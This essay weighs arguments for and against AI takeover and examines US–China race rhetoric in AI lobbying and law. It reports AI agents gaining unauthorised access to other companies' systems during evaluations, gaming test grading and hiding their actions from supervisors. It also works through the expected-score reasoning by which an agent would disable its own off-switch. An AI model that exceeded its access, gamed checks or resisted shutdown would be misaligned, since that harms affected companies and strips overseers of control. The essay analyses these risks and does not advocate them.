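If an AI misreads a cargo list, the mistake does harm only if people act on it, whereas in a takeover the AI itself acts, as in the film *Terminator 2* (1991). A military computer called Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. Researchers who warn of a takeover take seriously the part of the plot where people try to switch the machine off, but they don't expect self-awareness, hatred or skeletal metal robots.

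### The argument researchers make

The best-known recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, gave a more guarded version in a 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. Put together, their argument has six premises:

1. Developers can build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, since brains are physical systems and computers have advantages over them, such as speed and easy copying.
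2. Some of these systems will pursue goals over long periods without a person approving each step.
3. Developers can't specify the goal exactly, or check which goal training has produced.
4. A system pursuing almost any goal does better if nobody switches it off or retrains it, so it will tend to resist correction.
5. A system far more capable than people would succeed in resisting.
6. Its goal, pursued without limit, would leave no room for people.

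"Goal" here means only the result a system's choices tend to bring about. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, though nobody thinks it wants to win.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the third premise. Engineers don't write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and they can't tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in an unfamiliar situation. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but whose descendants enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. "We haven't yet figured out how to make AI care about humanity," Soares says in DT Next's *Loss of control*. He considers this an engineering problem that people could solve, given time.

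Bengio argues that a superintelligent, autonomous and goal-directed AI is dangerous unless its goals strictly include human wellbeing. His argument leaves open the possibility of a safe AI without goals of its own, and in 2025 he proposed building one, a "Scientist AI" that would only explain and predict. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want a worldwide halt.

They also differ in confidence. The book's title claims near-certainty, which requires every premise to be close to certain. If each of the six premises had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all of them hold would be about 26 percent. That is far below near-certainty that "everyone dies", but still more risk than most people would accept.

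### The Terminator objection

The classic complaint about takeover talk is that it attributes human drives to software. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They said animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems have not undergone. After Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science".

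This objection succeeds against the film. Someone who comes away believing that a chatbot resents its users or fears death has a belief that is false, or at least unsupported by evidence. But the fourth premise doesn't require a survival instinct, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out to LeCun in a public exchange after the article. Russell's example was a robot that fetches coffee, and adding numbers to it shows what the two men disagreed about.

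Suppose designers give an agent 1 point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. If no one interferes, it finishes 95 percent of the time, but there is a 10 percent chance that a supervisor switches it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Disabling the switch before starting takes a little time, which lowers its chance of finishing to 93 percent, but no one can then switch it off, so its expected score rises to 0.93. An agent that picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

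LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would leave out a safeguard. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.075 points for touching the switch reverses the choice if supervisors notice every attempt. If they notice one attempt in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 7.5 points. The penalty also works only if the designers have thought of every action that amounts to disabling a switch and training has produced an agent that follows the scoring rule. LeCun thought these were ordinary engineering problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers won't solve them in time, a disagreement that has nothing to do with robots from films.

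### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently both sides argued mostly from thought experiments and laboratory tests. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, part of a swarm of about 1,200, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they were trying to find out how the test was graded.

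Other cases followed. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside evaluations, and that the UK AI Security Institute reported another. By mid-September, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* counted four incidents for Anthropic, one for Meta and several more for OpenAI.

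These incidents support the third premise fairly directly. The developers wanted agents that were good at a test, but the agents pursued the score by means the developers had not intended and would have forbidden. They also give some support to the fourth premise, because the agents at Hugging Face tried to cover up what they had done. Hiding from supervisors is a way of avoiding correction, although it is a much smaller step than fighting a shutdown.

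They give the fifth premise almost no support. The Nation's writer, though firmly on the alarmed side, concedes that the agents didn't display superhuman intelligence. The agents also left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the attack, wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing a feeling, and no scale exists for measuring how close an attack is to takeover. To seize power, agents would have to survive a determined effort to remove them, keep themselves supplied with computing power, and gain control over institutions that people defend. Nothing of that kind happened. The agents did take unintended harmful action, which is serious for the companies whose computers they entered.

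Many security professionals blame the companies. Anthropic itself said that the three evaluations ran without the models' normal cybersecurity safeguards, and that misconfigured environments contributed. On this view, basic security measures would have prevented some of the incidents, which therefore tell people more about those measures than about the future of AI. But an agent that tries to access systems nobody asked it to access is also a problem, and better security doesn't explain why it tried.

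The usual word for this is "rogue", which Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. One of those issues is responsibility. "The agents went rogue" doesn't mention OpenAI, much as "AI almost started World War III" didn't mention the analyst. Soares called the attack "GPT's first felony", which casts the software, not its maker, as the criminal.

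The incident is alarming even when described without humanlike language, however. "OpenAI ran agents that broke into another company's systems while it was testing them" contains no mental words, and it is still bad news. Breakthrough Journal's sceptical *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But it objects that critics have used the humanlike language as an excuse to dismiss the claims altogether, and adds that software need not be self-aware to do terrible damage.

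### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to the takeover frame. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They still expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations change slowly and rightly hesitate to hand important decisions to systems they don't understand.

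Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI system can be extremely capable and still have access to very little. Writers who fear a takeover tend to assume that capable systems will acquire power, so they think safety depends on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from acquiring power by auditing and monitoring them, limiting their access and building in automatic stops. They accept much of the third of the six premises and try to keep the fifth from mattering.

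They apply this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips consumes the world's resources, including those people need to live. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal if it took the order literally, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that lacks common sense would fail in this way long before anyone trusted it with a factory. A deceptive system, which behaves well only until it has enough power, is harder to catch. But they regard deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internals, while it cannot examine theirs.

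The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes nearly every step of this argument. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, even if hospitals are cautious. Doctors began consulting ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system, and AI companies use their own newest models immediately. The group agrees that monitoring and limited access are valuable while AI is near human level. It doubts that they would work against a much more capable AI, just as a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined national spy agency.

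The summer's incidents partly support each side. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that bad behaviour would appear first in less critical settings, and it appeared during testing. Anthropic then froze and overhauled part of its training infrastructure, which is roughly the response they expected. But they also assumed that failing a test would do little harm, and these tests reached other people's computers.

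Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and will stay possible only with enough investment. In 2025 they had said that keeping control required no drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. The later position sounds more conditional, though it is still far from a prediction of takeover.

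The two frames call for conflicting remedies, so a government that wrongly believed either one would do real damage. If superintelligence may escape control, it makes sense to let very few organisations build it and to watch them closely. If AI is a normal technology, that policy concentrates power in a few companies, leaves everyone dependent on the same models, and keeps useful tools from the people who defend networks.

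### All-powerful machines and national rivalry

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, the editors wrote that "the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine" fuels competition between nations that want to benefit from the machine and control it. They said this helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulation. They also wrote that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves other communities out.

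People who warn of an AI takeover claim that AI will be immensely powerful and that its owner will not control it. The complaint about rivalry makes sense only if the audience takes in the first claim and misses the second. Such an audience will think the prize for winning has grown, which can lead players in the assurance game to rush, whereas people who take in both claims will see the shared-disaster game and hold back.

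Politicians may well drop the second half. President Trump's phrase "whoever wins AI wins" treats AI as a prize the winner keeps. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who writes for GZERO Media, observes that when Chinese officials worry about AI, they worry more about espionage and the Communist Party's grip on the country than about doomsday. Neither example shows that takeover warnings caused the rivalry, since both governments already had economic and military reasons to want AI. The passage from Nature asserts the effect but gives no evidence for it.

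An unfortunate effect would not make the warning false, either, and the editorial's critics focused on its treatment of the risk itself. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on an economics blog with little sympathy for AI pessimists, said the editors had dismissed the concern "pretty summarily, without engagement". Price and Connelly (2023), who have both held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied more fully in *Nature and the Machines*. They call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. (Experiments can test whether attention to extinction displaces other concerns.) Their main point is that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

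Price and Connelly's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggest a very crude standard taken from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. They argue that Nature's editors could not possibly have shown that the risk of extinction was that low.

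That seems right, but the standard is hard to apply. Aviation's figure is a rate per flight, and it isn't clear what the equivalent of a flight is for AI. The principle also needs a limit, because anyone can invent a catastrophe so large that no evidence could make it improbable enough to ignore. Price and Connelly limit it to cases where leading scientists in the field are worried. The dispute is then over how much weight to give the experts' worry, which became a public question in September 2026.

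### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In a thread on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

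Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his reply: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Both men were warning about future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and both said that current models are not an extinction threat.

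Coxon's most quoted sentence is a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, and he was well placed to make it about some of them. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, supported him in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). But Coxon wrote in his thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so his phrase "the people building AI" was too broad. Anthropic has also long presented itself as the safety-focused company, so it probably attracts people who were already worried when they joined.

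Bremmer argues that AI companies have a financial interest in making their models sound all-powerful, since Anthropic and OpenAI are moving towards selling shares to the public. That motive fits Coxon poorly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when employees begin to own their stock, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what the pressure to race would do next, which is a milder claim than "neither company is acting responsibly".

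The press mostly quoted the two men correctly but dropped their qualifications from the headlines. Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports a personal belief as a statement of what the chance is, and changes "more than 10%" to 10%. The article's summary adds that the danger applies "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from the post as other outlets quote it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) kept both "believes" and "more than" in a headline of similar length, so the qualifications would have fit. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* also told readers that the figure was not Anthropic's official estimate.

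The two deadlines were also easy to confuse. "By the end of the decade" meant within about four years, while "within the next decade" meant within ten. Someone who read about both men in one article could have attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's date.

### The missing route to extinction

Bremmer also objects that the argument for how AI will destroy the world is "vague". When an interviewer pressed Coxon for details, he mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Bremmer calls these crisis risks, which could cause panic and loss of life without ending civilisation. He says they justify anxiety and regulation, "not bunkers".

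The standard reply, which Yudkowsky has made for years, uses chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat him, since predicting them would take a grandmaster's skill. The comparison shows that being unable to say how a machine would take over doesn't prove we are safe, but it doesn't show that a takeover is possible. Chess has fixed rules and both players start with the same pieces, whereas a superintelligence would start with whatever access people had given it, which Narayanan and Kapoor think could be very little.

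Bremmer also points out that AI does not yet outperform most people at most tasks. This doesn't contradict Coxon and Hubinger, who both say that today's models can't cause extinction. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that an AI wouldn't have to surpass people in every field to be dangerous, only in enough of them.

Vague warnings make even a real danger harder to prevent. A government that knows how AI could kill people can guard against it, for example by screening orders for dangerous biological materials or protecting power grids. One that hears only "AI could kill everyone" is left with stopping AI or doing nothing. Killing every human is also a much more specific outcome than losing control of AI. People might lose control and survive, or suffer a disaster and recover. Campaigners who treat all of these outcomes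 as extinction are relying on the sixth premise, which has the least evidence, when the earlier premises would already support a good deal of caution.

### What a personal probability tells a reader

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects to Hubinger's number itself in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). Gold says most people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead will assume it is an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a track record of predicting one.

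Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a better-founded probability would need either a record of similar past events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a precise model, as poker players have of the deck. Human extinction caused by AI has neither, so estimates come from personal judgement and can differ by orders of magnitude. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled whether it would.

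The AI Futures Project answers that dangers everybody takes seriously are also very uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 percent. In early March 2020, some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to prepare for, because the forecast rested on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. Uncertainty about a danger is no reason to ignore it, so Hubinger's worry should be taken seriously, but this doesn't make his figure any more precise.

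Waiting won't reveal much about the figure either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and a reader trusts them equally. If humanity survives the decade, the reader should still give the first forecaster's view a weight of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.99), or about 48 percent, down from 50. Survival would barely help the reader choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and if extinction occurred, nobody would be left to compare them.

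Two researchers can also give the same number for different reasons. One might think there is a 20 percent chance of superintelligence within the decade and a 50 percent chance that it would kill everyone. The other might put those chances at 80 percent and 12.5 percent. Both would report 10 percent, although the first thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon and the second thinks people would probably survive it. They might support different policies.

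Hubinger's figure does show how worried he is. He thinks extinction is likely enough to dominate most other considerations, and since he gave only a lower limit, his real estimate could be 11 percent or 60. That is useful to know about someone who works on the problem every day, and it shows that not everyone at the AI companies privately thinks the danger is imaginary. His remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence got less attention in the headlines but is probably better evidence. It concerns the present state of his own field, which he knows first-hand, and other researchers can check it by asking Anthropic to show them a plan.

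## How race talk is used in lobbying and law

Race talk worsens policy only if it leads officials to make a mistake they would not have made otherwise. Lobbyists often mention China, but that alone doesn't show that officials acted differently as a result or that their actions were mistaken.

Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, offered a theory of how such talk works in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He argued that calling an issue a security matter is an act as well as a description, much as saying "I promise" is. The speaker claims that something precious, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that people would reject in normal politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or decisions without debate. Wæver called this securitisation, and if the audience rejects the claim, the speaker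 has only attempted it.

Governments usually securitise an issue (present it as a security threat) to gain power over people and companies, whereas AI companies often invoke the threat from China to ask for fewer rules. Either way, a question with many reasonable answers, such as how much testing a model needs, becomes a choice between winning and surrender. Securitisation theory does not settle whether the threat is real.

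Invoking China has had mixed success since 2018. Samm Sacks suggested that it nearly always works when she told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," and called this an open secret in Washington.

### From Facebook to the chip controls

Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018 because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He agreed that sensitive features such as facial recognition should require special consent, but said that restricting American innovation in such areas would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, adds that Zuckerberg's prepared notes described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones.

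Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards, but it had also failed to pass one before anyone mentioned China. The argument about China evidently did not protect Facebook everywhere. The Federal Trade Commission sued to break up the company in 2020, and in February 2021 a judge approved its $650 million settlement of a case under an Illinois law on facial data. Later that year the company shut down its facial recognition system.

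The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, had more success. In its 2021 report, the commission said that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request had only slightly more than doubled by 2024, but in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls that restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

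The controls are probably the best example of successful securitisation in AI policy, because the government used an executive rule to restrict trade in a largely civilian product with a country it was not fighting. But besides the race talk, officials had evidence that advanced chips help design weapons. According to Transformer, leading members of the administration became much more concerned about AGI only after ChatGPT came out, the month after the controls were introduced.

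The controls also may not have been a mistake. They seem to account for part of the American lead in computing power, and many people who want AI development to slow down support them. Liu and Widder, who compared official texts with online discussions in both countries, criticize the reasoning used to extend the controls. The controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, DeepSeek did well with that chip, and American officials took its success as a reason for more controls. Had DeepSeek failed, they could have said the controls were working. A policy is hard to correct if officials can treat any outcome as support for it, although they may also be right to close a gap they find in the controls.

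### The campaign against domestic rules

In 2024, opponents cited competition with China to argue against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

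Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give people a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. That may not have been his real reason, but race rhetoric isn't the only other explanation, since opponents had also argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and freely available models. A year later, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He was apparently willing to regulate frontier AI despite competition from China.

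On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. A week later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

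Republicans had promised the revocation in their 2024 platform, so R1 could not have caused it. Sacks was also wrong to imply that Chinese companies faced no such burden. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release. Sacks's race talk spread a false belief about China, but he used it to defend a decision that Trump had already made.

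That March, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the coming AI Action Plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China and finds that OpenAI invokes the country to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI also asked for relief from state laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

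The Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*. The industry got much of what it wanted, including faster permits, more government purchasing and pressure on states not to regulate, but it did not get the copyright change. The plan also called for some precautions, evidently considered compatible with winning: research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government tests of frontier models for national-security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

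The boldest request was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he opposed imposing "European-style regulations" on developers. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

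Most of those senators would have agreed that America should beat China, but appeals to that goal did not outweigh their other concerns, such as protecting children online and preserving their states' powers. Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, so the laws stay in force unless a court or Congress acts.

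### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. On this view, governments should win first and tidy up later. He says the belief needs three assumptions:

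1. Deregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows development enough to matter.
3. The security gained by arriving first exceeds the new dangers created by moving fast with few rules.

All of them must be true for the sacrifice to make sense, so Abiri needs to refute only one.

Abiri cites the Arena rankings as evidence against a lasting American lead. The American advantage in those rankings fell from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in about a year, even though America had roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. This is good evidence that money doesn't buy a large lead on everyday questions. But a gap of six or seven months remained in late 2026, and Aschenbrenner's argument requires only a short lead at the moment when AI begins to improve itself quickly. Abiri's evidence is therefore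 stronger against a comfortable lead of many years than against Aschenbrenner's argument.

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is weaker. He notes that British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised more money, that California's electric-car mandate helped create Tesla, and that the median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. The drug figures show that good regulators can work much faster than bad ones, but a 9.9-month review would still be longer than the American lead in AI. Abiri also mentions that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE for about six months. This supports his point that China regulates too, but it also shows that a safety rule caused a delay about as long as the gap between the two countries.

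The design of a rule matters more than these examples suggest. Suppose America leads by seven months and companies must test each finished model for one month before release. If they work on the next model during testing, every release comes a month late, and the lead falls to six months but shrinks no further. A rule that slowed development itself by 10 percent would shrink the lead by about 1.2 months every year, so it would disappear in just under six years if China's pace stayed the same. Someone who fears China could reasonably accept the testing rule and reject the slowdown.

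Abiri's third and best argument is that a national lead in AI gives little protection against any of the technology's main dangers. He divides these by when they might arrive: cyberattacks and mass disinformation soon, help with biological weapons later, and AGI that nobody can control later still. For instance, a terrorist who gets help from an American model is as dangerous as one who gets the same help from a foreign model. Some advocates of racing reply that democracies must reach AGI first so that they can build good values into it. Abiri answers that authoritarian states could steal or copy such a system and remove its safeguards.

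But if capabilities spread within months whatever anybody does, an American safety rule would prevent harm only for the months before a less careful developer catches up. Lasting protection would require other countries to adopt similar rules. Abiri accepts this and calls for international coordination.

His title, a play on mutually assured destruction, implies that both powers are dropping their rules. By his own account, Beijing has dropped far fewer. In 2023 it abandoned a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, but it kept security assessments and strict controls on content. He also attacks an extreme version of the view he opposes. Sam Altman, for example, asked the Senate in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That request may be self-serving, but it is compatible with believing that some oversight is worthwhile.

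### What senators heard

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) looks at how such ideas pass from companies to legislators. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped statements by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI companies advance American values.

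Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects fake media, described regulation as state-driven in China, rights-driven in Europe and market-driven in America, and warned against copying China. William Dally of Nvidia wanted senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies.

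Some of her best examples concern AI's benefits. Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Claims about China could lose their qualifications in the same way.

But Leach quotes representative statements and doesn't count them, so her study can't show how common AI nationalism was or whether it increased. It also can't show that senators learned it from the witnesses. Coons, for example, may well have distrusted the Communist Party already. The witnesses also included professors, news executives and former employees who had come to criticise AI companies.

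Leach argues that these beliefs made limits on AI seem impossible or un-American. Blumenthal did say he didn't expect a pause in AI development. Yet in September 2023, between the second and third hearings, he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. Congress did not adopt the proposal, but the two senators who had heard the most of this testimony still wanted to regulate the industry.

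### Who profits, and why it settles little

Many of those who describe AI development as a race profit from doing so. Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large military contracts. Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build an enormous data centre in Utah despite local opposition, said on CNN that anyone who wants China to lead should "just stop building data centers".

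These interests are a good reason to check what such people say, but they don't make it false. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". The claim looks false because nobody has produced evidence of such a project, and it would look just as false if Altman hadn't wanted money. By the same standard, it would be lazy to dismiss a critic such as Abiri because a Chinese university employs him.

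Some people who use the race frame have no obvious financial motive. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford, worked for the national security commission, and later helped shape the chip controls as an official. Abiri himself doubts that corporate interests can explain why sincere policymakers accept the frame. He suggests they are prone to "zero-sum bias", a tendency to see one side's gain as the other's loss even when both could benefit. Such a bias may explain why people believe in the race too readily, but showing that they are wrong requires evidence about AI and China.

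People who agree that America must win the AI race still disagree about whether to sell China advanced chips. Anthropic says that America must win and should therefore deny China these chips. Nvidia says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", and calls export controls misguided. David Sacks sided with Nvidia, arguing that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to develop its own.

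Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about selling chips to China because they mean different things by winning the AI race. Anthropic means reaching AGI first, which selling chips to a rival would undermine, while Nvidia means having the world depend on American technology, which requires selling them. Each definition also suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that want them. A legislator who knows only that a speaker believes in the race therefore can't easily predict which chip policy the speaker will support.

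Framing AI as a race affects which arguments people consider. Both sides of the chip dispute ask how America can win, and someone who thinks neither the US nor China should hurry must first explain why going slower wouldn't mean losing. Even Amodei's proposal for a slowdown included ways to keep China behind.

### The record of 2026

Trump rejected any slowdown in September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. America is "not going to be putting on brakes", he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year, and perhaps two, which is well above most estimates. Under Amodei's reasoning, a lead that long would give America more time for safety, but Trump took it as a reason to keep going and to share nothing.

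At the same summit, however, the two governments agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that they had already agreed in principle to talk when Trump visited Beijing in May. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the discussions might cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

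In the spring, Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation except the United States set the global standard. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November he told an American audience that the new US-China AI dialogue would include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He still seems to believe in the race. That same month he complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain chip exports to China.

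The White House accord of 29 September committed six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. States went further by passing laws. New York finalised its RAISE Act on frontier models, which takes effect in January 2027, and California's SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026.

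Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the leaders there that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi said that AI should always stay under human control. Trump said afterwards that the two had discussed AI, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) found few concrete gains for him in the public announcements.

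A new American rule that took effect on the day they met aims to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The rule followed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, so race talk may not be its only cause. Trump had put off tougher limits, explaining that you don't want to "insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He kept talking about winning in much the same way while he adjusted his policy around diplomatic meetings.

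A government wholly committed to the race would be unlikely to arrange to warn its rival about accidents or discuss how to test models. But the US government accepted no binding limit on American AI development that year. Abiri had predicted in 2025 that rivalry would reduce international efforts to statements of principle, and he remarked that the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety was to meet again. His prediction has mostly held so far. An incident channel is more practical than an agreement to meet again, but it wouldn't restrain either country's developers.

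Race talk only partly explains Trump's resistance to binding AI rules. In January 2025 he ordered federal agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, in every field. He would probably have resisted binding AI rules even if China had no AI industry. Race talk seems to have made his position easier to defend, especially to people who worry more about security than about regulation. It had much less influence on states, and on senators when he and his allies asked them to give up something they valued.

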